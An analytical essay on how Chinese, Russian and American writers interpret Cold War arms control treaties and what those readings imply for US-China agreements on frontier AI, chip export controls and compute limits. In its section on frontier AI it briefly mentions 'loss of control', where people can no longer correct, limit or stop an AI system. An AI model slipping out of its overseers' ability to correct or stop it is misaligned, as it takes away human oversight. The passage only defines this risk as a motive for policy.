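# How China, Russia and the United States read Cold War arms control, and what their readings mean for agreements on AI

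## The Cold War agreements and the three bodies of writing about them

In arms control, states agree to limit their weapons or the use of them while remaining rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the best-known arms control agreements between 1963 and 1991. Scholars and officials now look to those agreements for guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), another technology with military uses that rival states are developing at the same time. Their conclusions depend a good deal on which country they come from. American writers often treat arms control as a shared way to avoid war, while many Chinese writers treat it as a contest in which the stronger side protects its lead. Russian writers disagree about whether their country, which helped draft nearly all the treaties, got a fair bargain.

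China has long been suspicious of arms control. When the three existing nuclear powers opened talks on a test ban in 1958, the Chinese government assumed that they meant to keep their monopoly, according to Nancy Gallagher of the University of Maryland in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). But Gallagher also warns against the common American conclusion that China has no interest in arms control. Chinese governments have long called for complete nuclear disarmament and for pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, known as "no first use". They have tended to value declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while American governments have wanted numerical limits and detailed checking.

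### The agreements in order

The dates below come from the Council on Foreign Relations timeline *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* (by Masters and Baumgartner), the US government chronology *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, and a summary by the Arms Control Association. The exception is the date of the 1972 naval agreement, which comes from Gallagher's paper.

- June 1963: the hotline agreement, a direct link between the two governments for use in a crisis.
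- August 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- July 1968: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons forgo them and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.
- September 1971: the accidents agreement, which requires immediate notice of unexplained incidents that could set off a nuclear war.
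- 1972: the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a set of rules against provocative naval manoeuvres.
- May 1972: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a tight limit on missile defences; the United States withdrew in 2002.
- May 1972: the SALT I interim agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.
- June 1979: SALT II, a set of ceilings on missiles and bombers that never entered into force.
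- December 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres; the United States withdrew in 2019.
- May 1988: the launch notification agreement, which requires 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.
- July 1991: START I, a ceiling of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads a side.
- January 1993: START II, a deeper cut that never took effect.
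- May 2002: the Moscow Treaty, a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads with no inspection system of its own.
- April 2010: New START, a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads a side; it expired on 5 February 2026.

The hotline, the accidents agreement, the naval rules and the launch notices are confidence-building measures. They reduce misunderstanding but don't cut either side's forces. Gallagher writes that American officials long dismissed them as "arms control junk food", reasoning that a state can change its intentions much faster than its arsenal.

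The ABM Treaty relied on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side could still devastate the other after being struck first. The two governments deliberately limited their missile defences so that neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Verification is how one party checks that another is complying with an agreement. SALT II relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. The INF Treaty and START I also used on-site inspections.

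China joined only one treaty on this list, the NPT, and not until 1992. Daly and Litwak (2024) emphasize that absence in *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China*. In their account, American and Soviet officials learned a common vocabulary of parity and deterrence by negotiating in the early 1970s. China studied that vocabulary but took no part in the talks. Washington and Moscow argued over the vocabulary for the next half-century, so the contrast with China is easy to overstate. Still, China's absence explains why a Chinese official may know the text of the ABM Treaty well and feel no attachment to it.

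### Schelling and Halperin's case for cooperation between enemies

Much American thinking about these agreements comes from *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon reprints its central passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin wrote that the relation between potential enemies is not "one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides want to avoid an unwanted war, hold down the costs and risks of arming, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. They therefore saw arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, which a general could support without being a pacifist.

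The reasoning is based on the fear of surprise attack. If each side keeps its bombers on a few open airfields, whichever strikes first may destroy the other's force on the ground. In a crisis, each government then has a reason to attack even if it wants peace, because it suspects that the other is making the same calculation. If both forces are hard to destroy, because they are in submarines for example, striking first gains little and each government can safely wait. Each side therefore has an interest in the safety of its *enemy's* retaliatory weapons as well as its own. Henry Kissinger also concluded at the time that both sides should try to develop forces that the other could not destroy.

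By this reasoning, a missile too inaccurate to hit enemy silos but accurate enough to destroy a city is comparatively safe to own, because it gives neither side an incentive to shoot first. Arms control might therefore mean more weapons of certain types, and it might come through unilateral steps or tacit understandings as well as treaties, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). In the autumn of 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges. The Arms Control Association puts the resulting cuts at roughly 5,000 deployed American and 13,000 deployed Russian warheads. It also reports serious doubts about how far Russia carried out its part, a usual problem with understandings that lack inspections.

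Not every American strategist accepted the argument. The futurist Herman Kahn held that the United States could do most to reduce nuclear risk by optimising its own offensive and defensive forces. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts his critics' reply that measures one superpower sees as self-protection can push the other towards an arms race or a war that neither wants. Donald Brennan, who edited another founding volume of 1961, set a stricter test than Schelling and Halperin did, requiring arms control to remove more danger than it introduced. He later broke with his colleagues when they turned against missile defence. By the winter of 1985, according to the historian James Cameron, Schelling had grown unhappy with the state of the negotiations.

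The argument is also limited by its starting point. Schelling and Halperin considered two states that could already do each other terrible harm, and asked how they might live with that. A state still trying to acquire such a force gains much less from the bargain. China was in that position in 1961, three years before its first nuclear test.

### What Snyder saw and what he inferred

The case for cooperation also assumed that the other side would reason in roughly the same way. American analysts had made poor forecasts on that assumption. In 1955 they predicted a Soviet fleet of nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 a force of 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961. Neither forecast came true. Soviet leaders had decided that about 200 intercontinental missiles were enough for the early 1960s, and were spending more on air defence than on long-range attack. The historian Kyle Balzer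 describes this episode in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) and blames "mirror-imaging", meaning that the analysts filled the gaps in their evidence with what the United States would have done. Few of them read what Soviet officers wrote. According to Lambeth's *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, only a small group of specialists studied Soviet doctrine for most of two decades.

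Jack Snyder introduced the idea of strategic culture in a 1977 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military. Strategic culture is the set of lasting beliefs and habits about force, threat and bargaining that members of a country's security elite supposedly share. American planners had become interested in limited nuclear war. They imagined that even after the first few explosions, both sides might avoid hitting some targets and using some kinds of weapon, so that each still had something to lose and a reason to stop.

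Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, examined Soviet doctrine and the history, institutions and politics that had shaped it. He found that American ideas of restraint during a nuclear war clashed with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, and inferred that Soviet leaders might not follow American rules if such a war came. This was conjecture, since no one had seen Soviet leaders fight a nuclear war, and Snyder qualified it. He noted that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that deep beliefs could change slowly with technology and circumstances, and that the temptations and constraints of an actual crisis might matter as much as doctrine.

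Later writers on strategic culture have often dropped the caveats. Within a few years researchers were also applying the concept to the United States. A report that the Hudson Institute (1981) produced for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency lists both American and Soviet strategic culture among its subjects. Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who did much to spread the concept, described an American style marked by faith in technology, impatience and a habit of moralising about conflict. Scholars still dispute whether strategic culture explains what states do or is just another name for it.

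Snyder (1988) later complicated this picture by arguing that Soviet strategic thinking had contained several schools since the 1950s, and that the one dominant under Khrushchev and Brezhnev was losing ground to civilian reformers who spoke of "mutual security". He attributed the change to the Soviet economy's need for reform and to the politics of Gorbachev's supporters among the intelligentsia. A strategic culture that can shift that far in a few years, because a new leader needs different allies, is a weaker guide to the future than a hasty reading of the 1977 study might suggest.

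### Who writes in Beijing, Moscow and Washington

Some Chinese writing on arms control comes from military academies, whose textbooks teach officers how to think about deterrence and war. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues white papers that set out the official position in established wording. University specialists write more freely and in more detail, and several are regulars at meetings with Americans. Li Bin of Tsinghua University is one of the most prominent.

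Li's account of how China and the United States think about security, which Gallagher summarises, is among the most useful for AI, though it concerns nuclear weapons. Li argues that Americans think in terms of threats, meaning hostile actors that the right mix of penalties can deter, while Chinese experts think in terms of challenges, which include China's own weaknesses. Lagging behind in understanding a technology is one such weakness, because the country that leads may exploit the gap deliberately or cause harm by accident. Chinese nuclear, space and missile-defence projects therefore serve partly to avoid "technological surprise" and partly to give China a say when others write the rules.

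The two sides also disagree about where trust comes from. American negotiators expect it to grow out of cooperation on narrow, practical matters. Their Chinese counterparts want to agree first on the general character of the relationship, because they think such an agreement makes specific measures possible. The same difference affects how each side understands "strategic stability". Americans use the phrase to mean a balance in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build weapons. Chinese analysts pay more attention to the political relationship than to the details of the military balance, and often prefer the term "strategic trust".

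In Russia, the sharpest division is between people who helped build the treaty system and people who think it is no longer useful. Alexei Arbatov, a scholar at the Primakov Institute in Moscow and a former deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, took part in the START negotiations. He has defended negotiated limits ever since, arguing that Russia would miss the predictability they provide. Sergei Karaganov, who long led the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, a Moscow association of officials and experts, regards the old style of treaty bargaining as outdated. In 2023 he called on Russia to lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons, so that fear would restore the caution he thinks the West has lost. Dmitri Trenin, who ran the Moscow centre of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foundation, until 2022, has moved close to Karaganov's view, though Western readers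 once counted him among the moderates.

Suspicion of arms control also has a long history in Moscow. Soviet diplomats in the 1920s called for sweeping disarmament and dismissed Western talk of "arms limitation" as a mask, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*. Lenin thought voluntary disarmament was a pacifist illusion and wanted revolutionaries to disarm their enemies by force. Half a century later, the Soviet Union was negotiating numerical limits on weapons with Richard Nixon.

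American writers are also divided. Those in the stability school think policy should aim to deter a major nuclear war while keeping arms and anxiety low. Ermarth's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* splits this aim into "arms race stability" and "crisis stability", and treats the two as the essence of American doctrine. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, gave the school its best-known model, in which the Soviet Union would match any American buildup, so American restraint might induce Soviet restraint.

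James Schlesinger, then a RAND strategist and later defence secretary, called this model "half-baked". He argued that Soviet bureaucracies reacted slowly and expensively, and that the United States should exploit this. His colleague Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, recalled that Schlesinger wanted to outlast the Soviets and encourage them to spend money on things that threatened America less. Writers in this tradition see an arms control agreement as part of a long competition, worth signing when it steers the rivalry towards areas where America is strong.

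Balzer's essay in The Strategy Bridge openly sides with Schlesinger. His best evidence is that the Soviet build-up continued after American strategic forces levelled off in the late 1960s. This counts against McNamara's model, but it tells us less about treaties, because the restraint was one-sided and the two countries signed the first ceilings only in 1972.

Balzer also quotes a leading Chinese official as saying of American strategists, "Our great hero was Andy Marshall." One remark is thin evidence, but it suggests that the Chinese idea of arms control as a contest may come partly from reading Americans.

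### How far the texts can be trusted

Censorship makes it harder to tell what Chinese and Russian authors think. Chinese authors write under party supervision, and officers who contribute to a military textbook do not argue with state policy in print. In Russia, a law of March 2022 made it an offence to "discredit" the armed forces, which limits what scholars still living there can safely publish. Under these conditions, an article that repeats the official line is weak evidence of its author's opinion, while one that departs from it is better evidence because the author took a risk or had permission. Some specialists have moved abroad. Tong Zhao, who wrote *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* (2021), worked in Beijing for years and now works in Washington, where he can write more freely but probably hears less from Chinese officials.

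Translation introduces another distortion. The China scholar David Shambaugh, whom Gallagher cites, finds the Chinese armed forces "actually quite transparent" on many subjects in their Chinese-language publications, which American scholars seldom use or translate. English readers therefore see only a small sample, and alarming passages are the most likely to be included. Some words also lack exact equivalents. Russian has separate words for disarmament by choice (*razoruzhenie*) and disarming someone by force, while English uses one word for both. The Chinese *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who proposes talks on AI *anquan* may mean faulty software, foreign spies or both. The five nuclear powers of the NPT have compiled a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which Gallagher thinks is useful for practical purposes but does not help with the deeper differences.

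The widest gap is between what people publish and what states do. In 1982 the Soviet Union declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first, but it did not bring its operational plans and training into line with that promise, and its public statements did not reveal the discrepancy.

China's build-up is a more recent warning against relying on any single text. In 2019 Gallagher explained why China, which saw nuclear weapons as a minimum means of retaliation, had not "yet" undertaken a major build-up. By 2024 Daly and Litwak treated the expansion of China's arsenal as a given, though its no-first-use pledge had not changed. Gallagher's own rule of thumb, which holds up better, is that an explanation is more believable when words and actions agree across several issues and over many years.

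American writing also needs to be read with care, for reasons other than censorship. A think-tank paper may describe the policy its author hopes to make in the next administration, and one president may leave a treaty that another signed. For all three countries, a textbook is good evidence of what officers learn, and a white paper is good evidence of what a government wants others to hear, but neither shows what the leadership will accept in a negotiation.

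### Frontier AI, compute and chip controls

The AI proposals that borrow from this history mostly concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, code and other data, and they can write software, help with research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the proposals aim to prevent *loss of control*, when people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of *compute*, the chips and processing time needed to train and run it. Anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it, because it is a file, but the chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, so people who want to limit AI often begin by counting chips.

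The US government has already acted on that fact on its own. In October 2022 the Commerce Department, citing military uses, began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has revised the rules repeatedly since, tightening some and loosening others. Many American officials regard these export controls as a security measure separate from any future agreement. Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to hold back their country's development. Any American proposal for a joint limit on frontier AI therefore comes from a country that is already restricting China's access to compute, and Chinese readers who learned about arms control from the test ban of 1963 can easily see it as another attempt to hold China back.

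## The 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: do agreements protect those already ahead?

By the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had set off several hundred nuclear explosions between them, while China had yet to test a bomb. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, banned all nuclear tests except those underground. That exception suited the three states that wrote the treaty. American, Soviet and British scientists already had years of data, and they could afford the shafts and instruments that underground tests require. Testing in the atmosphere is much easier for a new nuclear program. China held its first test in October 1964 on top of a steel tower in the Xinjiang desert, and its engineers did not manage an underground test until 1969.

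The Chinese government's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) came out on the day of China's first nuclear test. It repeats Beijing's charge of 31 July 1963, made less than a week after the three powers concluded the treaty, that the test ban was "a big fraud". Much of the argument concerns what the treaty did not ban. Washington had said openly that it would keep testing underground and keep making and stockpiling nuclear weapons, and it conducted several dozen underground tests over the following year. On this reading, the nuclear powers had given up the kind of test they no longer needed and asked every other country to do the same.

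In the statement, the Chinese government also argued that once America's opponents had the bomb too, American threats would work less well and abolition would become more likely. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it wrote of the nuclear powers. The same document contains China's original no-first-use pledge.

Beijing had a grievance against Moscow too. By the Chinese account, the Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China develop nuclear weapons, then cancelled the agreement in June 1959. Four years later, Moscow signed the test ban treaty with the United States, China's main enemy.

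Washington and Moscow told a happier story. John F. Kennedy presented the treaty on television as a first step away from war, and quoted what he called an ancient Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles. The Soviet government defended it against Beijing in a series of public statements that August. American officials still treat it as a beginning. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, lists it with the hotline as the first fruits of the Cuban missile crisis, which he thinks gave both sides a visceral sense of what they had to prevent. (McGuire worked on Russian arms control at the State Department and later led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, so he knows both subjects from the inside.)

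Kennedy also used the test ban talks to explore action against the Chinese nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take such action himself or stand aside while the United States did. Khrushchev was not interested. Chinese leaders had not seen Harriman's instructions, but their guess about American motives was fairly accurate.

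Chinese leaders were less accurate about the treaty's effect. China did not sign, so the ban did not bind it, and it went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France also refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. The signatories' arsenals did keep growing, as Beijing had said they would, with the help of several hundred more underground tests. But the treaty also spared people in China and elsewhere a good deal of radioactive fallout.

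The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides states much more plainly than the test ban does. It recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member must stay without nuclear weapons and accept inspections of its civilian reactors. The nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, but with no deadline, and all members keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The Soviet government wanted the treaty largely because it would keep West Germany from getting the bomb, a danger the Chinese had also complained about in 1964. The treaty most disadvantaged states that could have built nuclear weapons but had not done so in time. India, the most important of them, never signed and still calls the treaty discriminatory.

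China had met the NPT's deadline for recognition as a nuclear power with two years to spare, so it joined in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. An essay from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes the Cold War nuclear order as having two pillars: deterrence and arms control among the armed states, and abstinence by the rest under the NPT. Beijing accepted the second pillar, which protects its position, and has mostly kept away from the first. The annex to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the Chinese government's most recent white paper on the subject, lists the treaties China has joined. The NPT comes first, followed by the comprehensive test ban that China signed in 1996, but the list does not include the 1963 treaty.

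### Chinese assessments from Obama to Biden

China remained suspicious of arms control after joining the NPT. *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) examines what Chinese strategists and arms control experts wrote from Barack Obama's first term to the start of Joe Biden's. A shorter account of the study, *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021), reports that many of them regard American calls for arms control as a trap. They suspect the United States of wanting to lock in its nuclear superiority and weaken China's deterrent while looking virtuous.

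The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the most authoritative text in the study, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. The word sounds fiercer in English than in Chinese, because Communist Party writers use it for problems as varied as corruption and floods. The textbook also says that agreements between Washington and Moscow served China by lowering the risk of nuclear war and holding down military spending, but it warns that their success would bring pressure on China to join. This is a sensible position for any third party, because it benefits when its rivals disarm but loses if it has to disarm with them.

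According to Hiim and Trøan, Chinese distrust grew over the decade. Chinese observers dismissed Obama's vision of a world without nuclear weapons as "hollow talk" and pointed to American modernisation plans. Under Donald Trump, many read the invitation to three-way talks with Russia as an attempt to blame China for the expected collapse of New START. Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, added to the distrust by saying that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Tong Zhao, quoted in The Japan Times (2020), said Beijing saw the American push as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile". Chinese analysts welcomed Biden's extension of New START in 2021, but still expected him to claim the moral high ground while pursuing superiority.

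Hiim and Trøan call this view "overly cynical", though not completely unwarranted, since American officials had made few specific proposals that would have served Chinese interests. They think Beijing would find it almost impossible to accept an agreement limited to nuclear weapons, and that Washington would have to be willing to negotiate on missile defence. Their evidence is what experts said openly, so it is a better guide to expert opinion than to what Xi Jinping might sign.

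The Chinese scholar Wu (2025) has since offered a less sinister explanation in *Keeping Pace with the Times*. He argues that American arms control theory comes from a contest between near-equals, while China developed its own tradition as the weaker party. In that tradition, military modernisation comes before reassurance, and secrecy is essential. The secrecy makes military sense because a country with only a few dozen missiles helps an attacker by revealing their number and locations, whereas a country with thousands of warheads loses little by publishing the total.

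Wu does not think China should stay that way. In *Foreign Affairs Review*, a journal supervised by the Chinese foreign ministry, Wu urged Beijing to learn from the American-Soviet negotiations, especially the two sides' regular meetings and openness about new weapons. The article's publication there suggests that the 2013 textbook does not represent all Chinese opinion.

### Freezes, ceilings and percentage cuts

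Whether a limit protects the leader depends largely on the kind of limit. If one rival has 100 weapons and the other has 10, an agreement to freeze both forces preserves the leader's ten-to-one advantage and keeps the follower from catching up. The leader gives up only weapons it has not yet built.

An equal ceiling instead helps the follower, provided it can afford to build up to the limit. If the leader has 100 weapons and the follower has 10, a limit of 50 each requires the leader to scrap half its force and lets the follower multiply its own by five. A limit of 100 would require no cuts from the leader but would still let the follower catch up.

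An equal percentage cut is often not the fairest of the three rules, although it looks that way. If both sides halve their forces, they end with 50 and 5 weapons, still a ratio of ten to one. Suppose the leader has a nine in ten chance of destroying each enemy weapon in a surprise attack. Before the cut, the follower has about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of its ten weapons survives to retaliate. With five weapons, the chance falls to 41 per cent. The leader's attack is no weaker than before, because it still has ten weapons for each target, and some of its own 50 would almost certainly survive even if the follower could somehow attack just as effectively. The same percentage cut can therefore deprive the smaller party of its deterrent while doing very little to weaken the larger one.

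Estimates from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which RSIS (2024), a Singapore institute, cites, put the American stockpile at 3,708 warheads in January 2024 and the Chinese one at about 500. China's build-up has continued since. For compute, McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms do. The three rules then give these results:

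| Rule | Example | Warheads (US and China, January 2024) | AI computing power produced in 2026 (US firms = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 and 10 | 3,708 and 500 | 100 and 2 |
| Freeze | 100 and 10 | 3,708 and 500 | 100 and 2 |
| Equal ceiling | 50 and up to 50 | 1,000 and up to 1,000 | 50 and up to 50 |
| Cut by half | 50 and 5 | 1,854 and 250 | 50 and 1 |

The first two rows match only on the day of signature. In 2021 the *Bulletin* estimated that China had about 350 warheads, so a freeze that year would have left it with some 150 fewer than it actually had by January 2024, and the gap would be a good deal larger by now. Halving both stockpiles would have put China well below its 2021 level. A ceiling of 1,000 would have let China double its force while the United States dismantled nearly three-quarters of its own, and it is hard to imagine the US Senate approving that.

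A negotiator can also make the gap between two arsenals look larger or smaller by choosing which warheads to count. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, compares only deployed warheads, with 24 for China and the 1,550 that New START then allowed the United States, a ratio of about sixty-five to one. Total stockpiles give a ratio of about seven to one. Both ratios are correct, but China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, so the deployed count understates the strength it would have after some weeks of crisis.

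McGuire's 2 per cent figure for compute should be read with caution, because he wants tighter export controls and because it measures what China makes rather than what Chinese companies can use. He says these companies also buy American chips, rent them through foreign data centres and smuggle them. The gap in usable compute is therefore smaller, but still large enough that the choice of rule matters.

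A common proposal for limiting frontier AI is to cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. Export controls take away most of the cap's appeal to China, although in theory it should suit a lagging country best because it leaves room to grow. China could make little use of that room while it cannot buy the chips and the United States decides whether anyone may sell them. It would be nearly frozen at its current level until its own chip factories caught up. It could still gain if the cap were low enough to force American companies to cut back, for example from 100 units of compute to 50 while China stayed at 2. If the cap is above everything American companies already do, China gains nothing today and gives up the right to overtake them later.

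Licensing has more in common with the NPT. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to pass safety tests before it could train or release a powerful model. Companies that already have such models would probably write the tests, since they know most about the dangers, and a late starter would have to meet standards that did not exist when the leaders were at the same stage. The tests might be good and written in good faith, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the system in effect set a cut-off date, and which side of it China was on.

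Americans have a similar worry about Chinese rules. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn that if Beijing's standards spread through the United Nations and the developing world, they would lower barriers for Chinese AI companies and raise costs for American ones.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. The talks produced no agreement or joint statement. In the usual American account, the two delegations came with different aims. McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts to explain where the shared risks were greatest, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a similar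 but milder account, in which the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail and the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who aimed to get the controls lifted.

The Chinese delegation included more than diplomats. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China, alongside the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The list does not show who spoke or how much they knew about machine learning, and an agency with good engineers may still send an official with a prepared text. McGuire and Singer may therefore be right about the conversation, even if they simplify who attended.

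The Chinese foreign ministry released its account through the social media channel of its department for North America and Oceania. The head of that department, Yang Tao, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the account. China probably regards the meeting as part of its relations with America, since it put its specialist on those relations in charge, and this fits its preference for settling the relationship first.

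The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) that the two sides discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it, and that China also took a firm stance against American "restrictions and suppression". PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the United States raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, without saying publicly what kind of misuse it meant. Each government therefore spent part of the day on the other's conduct, although most American retellings leave out the American complaint.

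Tong Zhao told the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the talks that China had two other motives. He said Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence through such discussions even if Washington would not cooperate on developing AI, and that it wanted to look like a responsible power with a leading role in global governance. Neither motive was to get the chip controls lifted, though the article was written before the talks began.

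Export controls remain the obstacle. Singer argues that Washington should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want more contact than McGuire does, but they too would keep export controls off the agenda and limit the talks to exchanging technical practice. Drawing on Geneva, they advise both governments to send senior officials together with real technical experts. Analysts at RSIS doubt that anyone can fully separate AI from the rest of the US-China relationship.

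The United States has a good reason for refusing to negotiate over chips. Once chips are negotiable, China has an incentive to hold back on safety until it gets them, and chips are hard to take back if China breaks its promise. To China, the same rule seems to mean that its own development is always up for discussion but American restrictions never are. The two governments disagree about what the talks are about, and better briefing papers will not resolve that.

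### What Beijing asks for in its own documents

China's white paper of November 2025 repeats much of the 1964 argument. It still says that China built the bomb to break a nuclear monopoly. It also says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions" first and that the other nuclear powers should join "when conditions are ripe", but it gives no number for when that would be.

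Under this proposal, the leader cuts its forces and the follower promises only to keep its own at the minimum it needs, a level it sets for itself. None of the three rules in the example describes this arrangement. It strongly favours the country that is behind, even if American proposals tend to favour the one that is ahead. The Chinese government also considers openness about intentions more useful than openness about numbers, and gives its no-first-use pledge as the best example. The essay from the University of Technology Sydney concludes that Beijing is mainly interested in making its deterrence relationship with the United States more equal, and less in arms control or disarmament as such.

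Jiang points out in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the white paper is also the first to give a chapter to newer technologies. On AI, the government asks for human control over weapons and for rules made at the United Nations. It also objects to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" and to an overextended idea of national security, plainly meaning the chip controls. Elsewhere in the document, it complains more broadly that a handful of countries restrict the developing world's access to peaceful technology "in the name of nonproliferation". China has made the same complaint at the United Nations since 2021, when it first put forward a resolution against such restrictions.

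The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) has thirteen points, most of them about growth. It calls on governments to build data centres and power supplies faster, share data, help poorer countries use AI, and "reduce and remove technology barriers". The one point on safety covers risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. The plan does not propose a limit on how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use. This is what one would expect from a country that thinks it has too little compute, though readers used to the American debate about loss of control may find it evasive.

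The phrase "equal rights to develop and use AI", which many writers attribute to the Action Plan, comes from an earlier text by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In it, the ministry also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI. When Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference that published the plan, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). According to Dawn, he also called for equal rights to use AI and named the shortage of AI chips as a bottleneck.

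China is less consistent on this point than its diplomats suggest. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries decide who may buy nuclear equipment, and it is one of the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. It also has its own export control law, and in December 2024 it introduced a new list of restricted civilian goods with military uses. Chinese officials would answer that they object only to discriminatory controls imposed outside the United Nations, though India might say that the NPT was discriminatory too.

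### How the two suspicions hold up

McGuire believes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. The Geneva complaint and Li's remark about chips in a speech on governance support him, but a government that sincerely feared a second test ban would have said the same things. Asking for chips shows that China wants them, but not whether it also cares about safety. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says that China does care and has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue, but such a centre would be unlikely to publish the opposite view.

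A more telling case, which McGuire mentions, is the 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. China received no technology in return, so it will sign an AI commitment without that incentive. But the agreement did not require China to give up anything it wanted, and a limit on frontier models would.

The best evidence for the Chinese suspicion is McGuire's recommendation. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and to negotiate afterwards, when he expects China to be frightened enough to accept limits and keep to them. A former official in charge of the subject is thus openly proposing to lock in an advantage. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state television, has warned that safety talks could become another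 attempt to contain China, according to a September 2026 column that Jewish World Review reposted.

But he writes as a private analyst, and American chip rules have moved in both directions since 2022, which they would not have done if Washington thought only of holding China back. An even greater problem for the Chinese reading is that many of the Americans who care most about their country's lead are firmly against arms control, when they ought to favour it if it were simply a way for the strong to stay ahead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the fact that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. They do not want the United States to bargain over it because they fear that an agreement would hold back the leading country, which an equal ceiling would certainly do.

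This quarrel depends partly on whether the export controls work, and estimates of the American lead differ widely. McGuire puts the lead in AI models at eight months and says the controls have materially slowed China. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from twelve to fourteen, and notes that it shrank while Washington was tightening the rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* concludes that American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese high technology in general and may have pushed China towards self-reliance. The shrinking gap doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls, but it does make a lead of twenty-four months look optimistic. If the lead is really down to a few months, Washington is losing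 a good deal of Chinese goodwill over controls that gain it rather little time.

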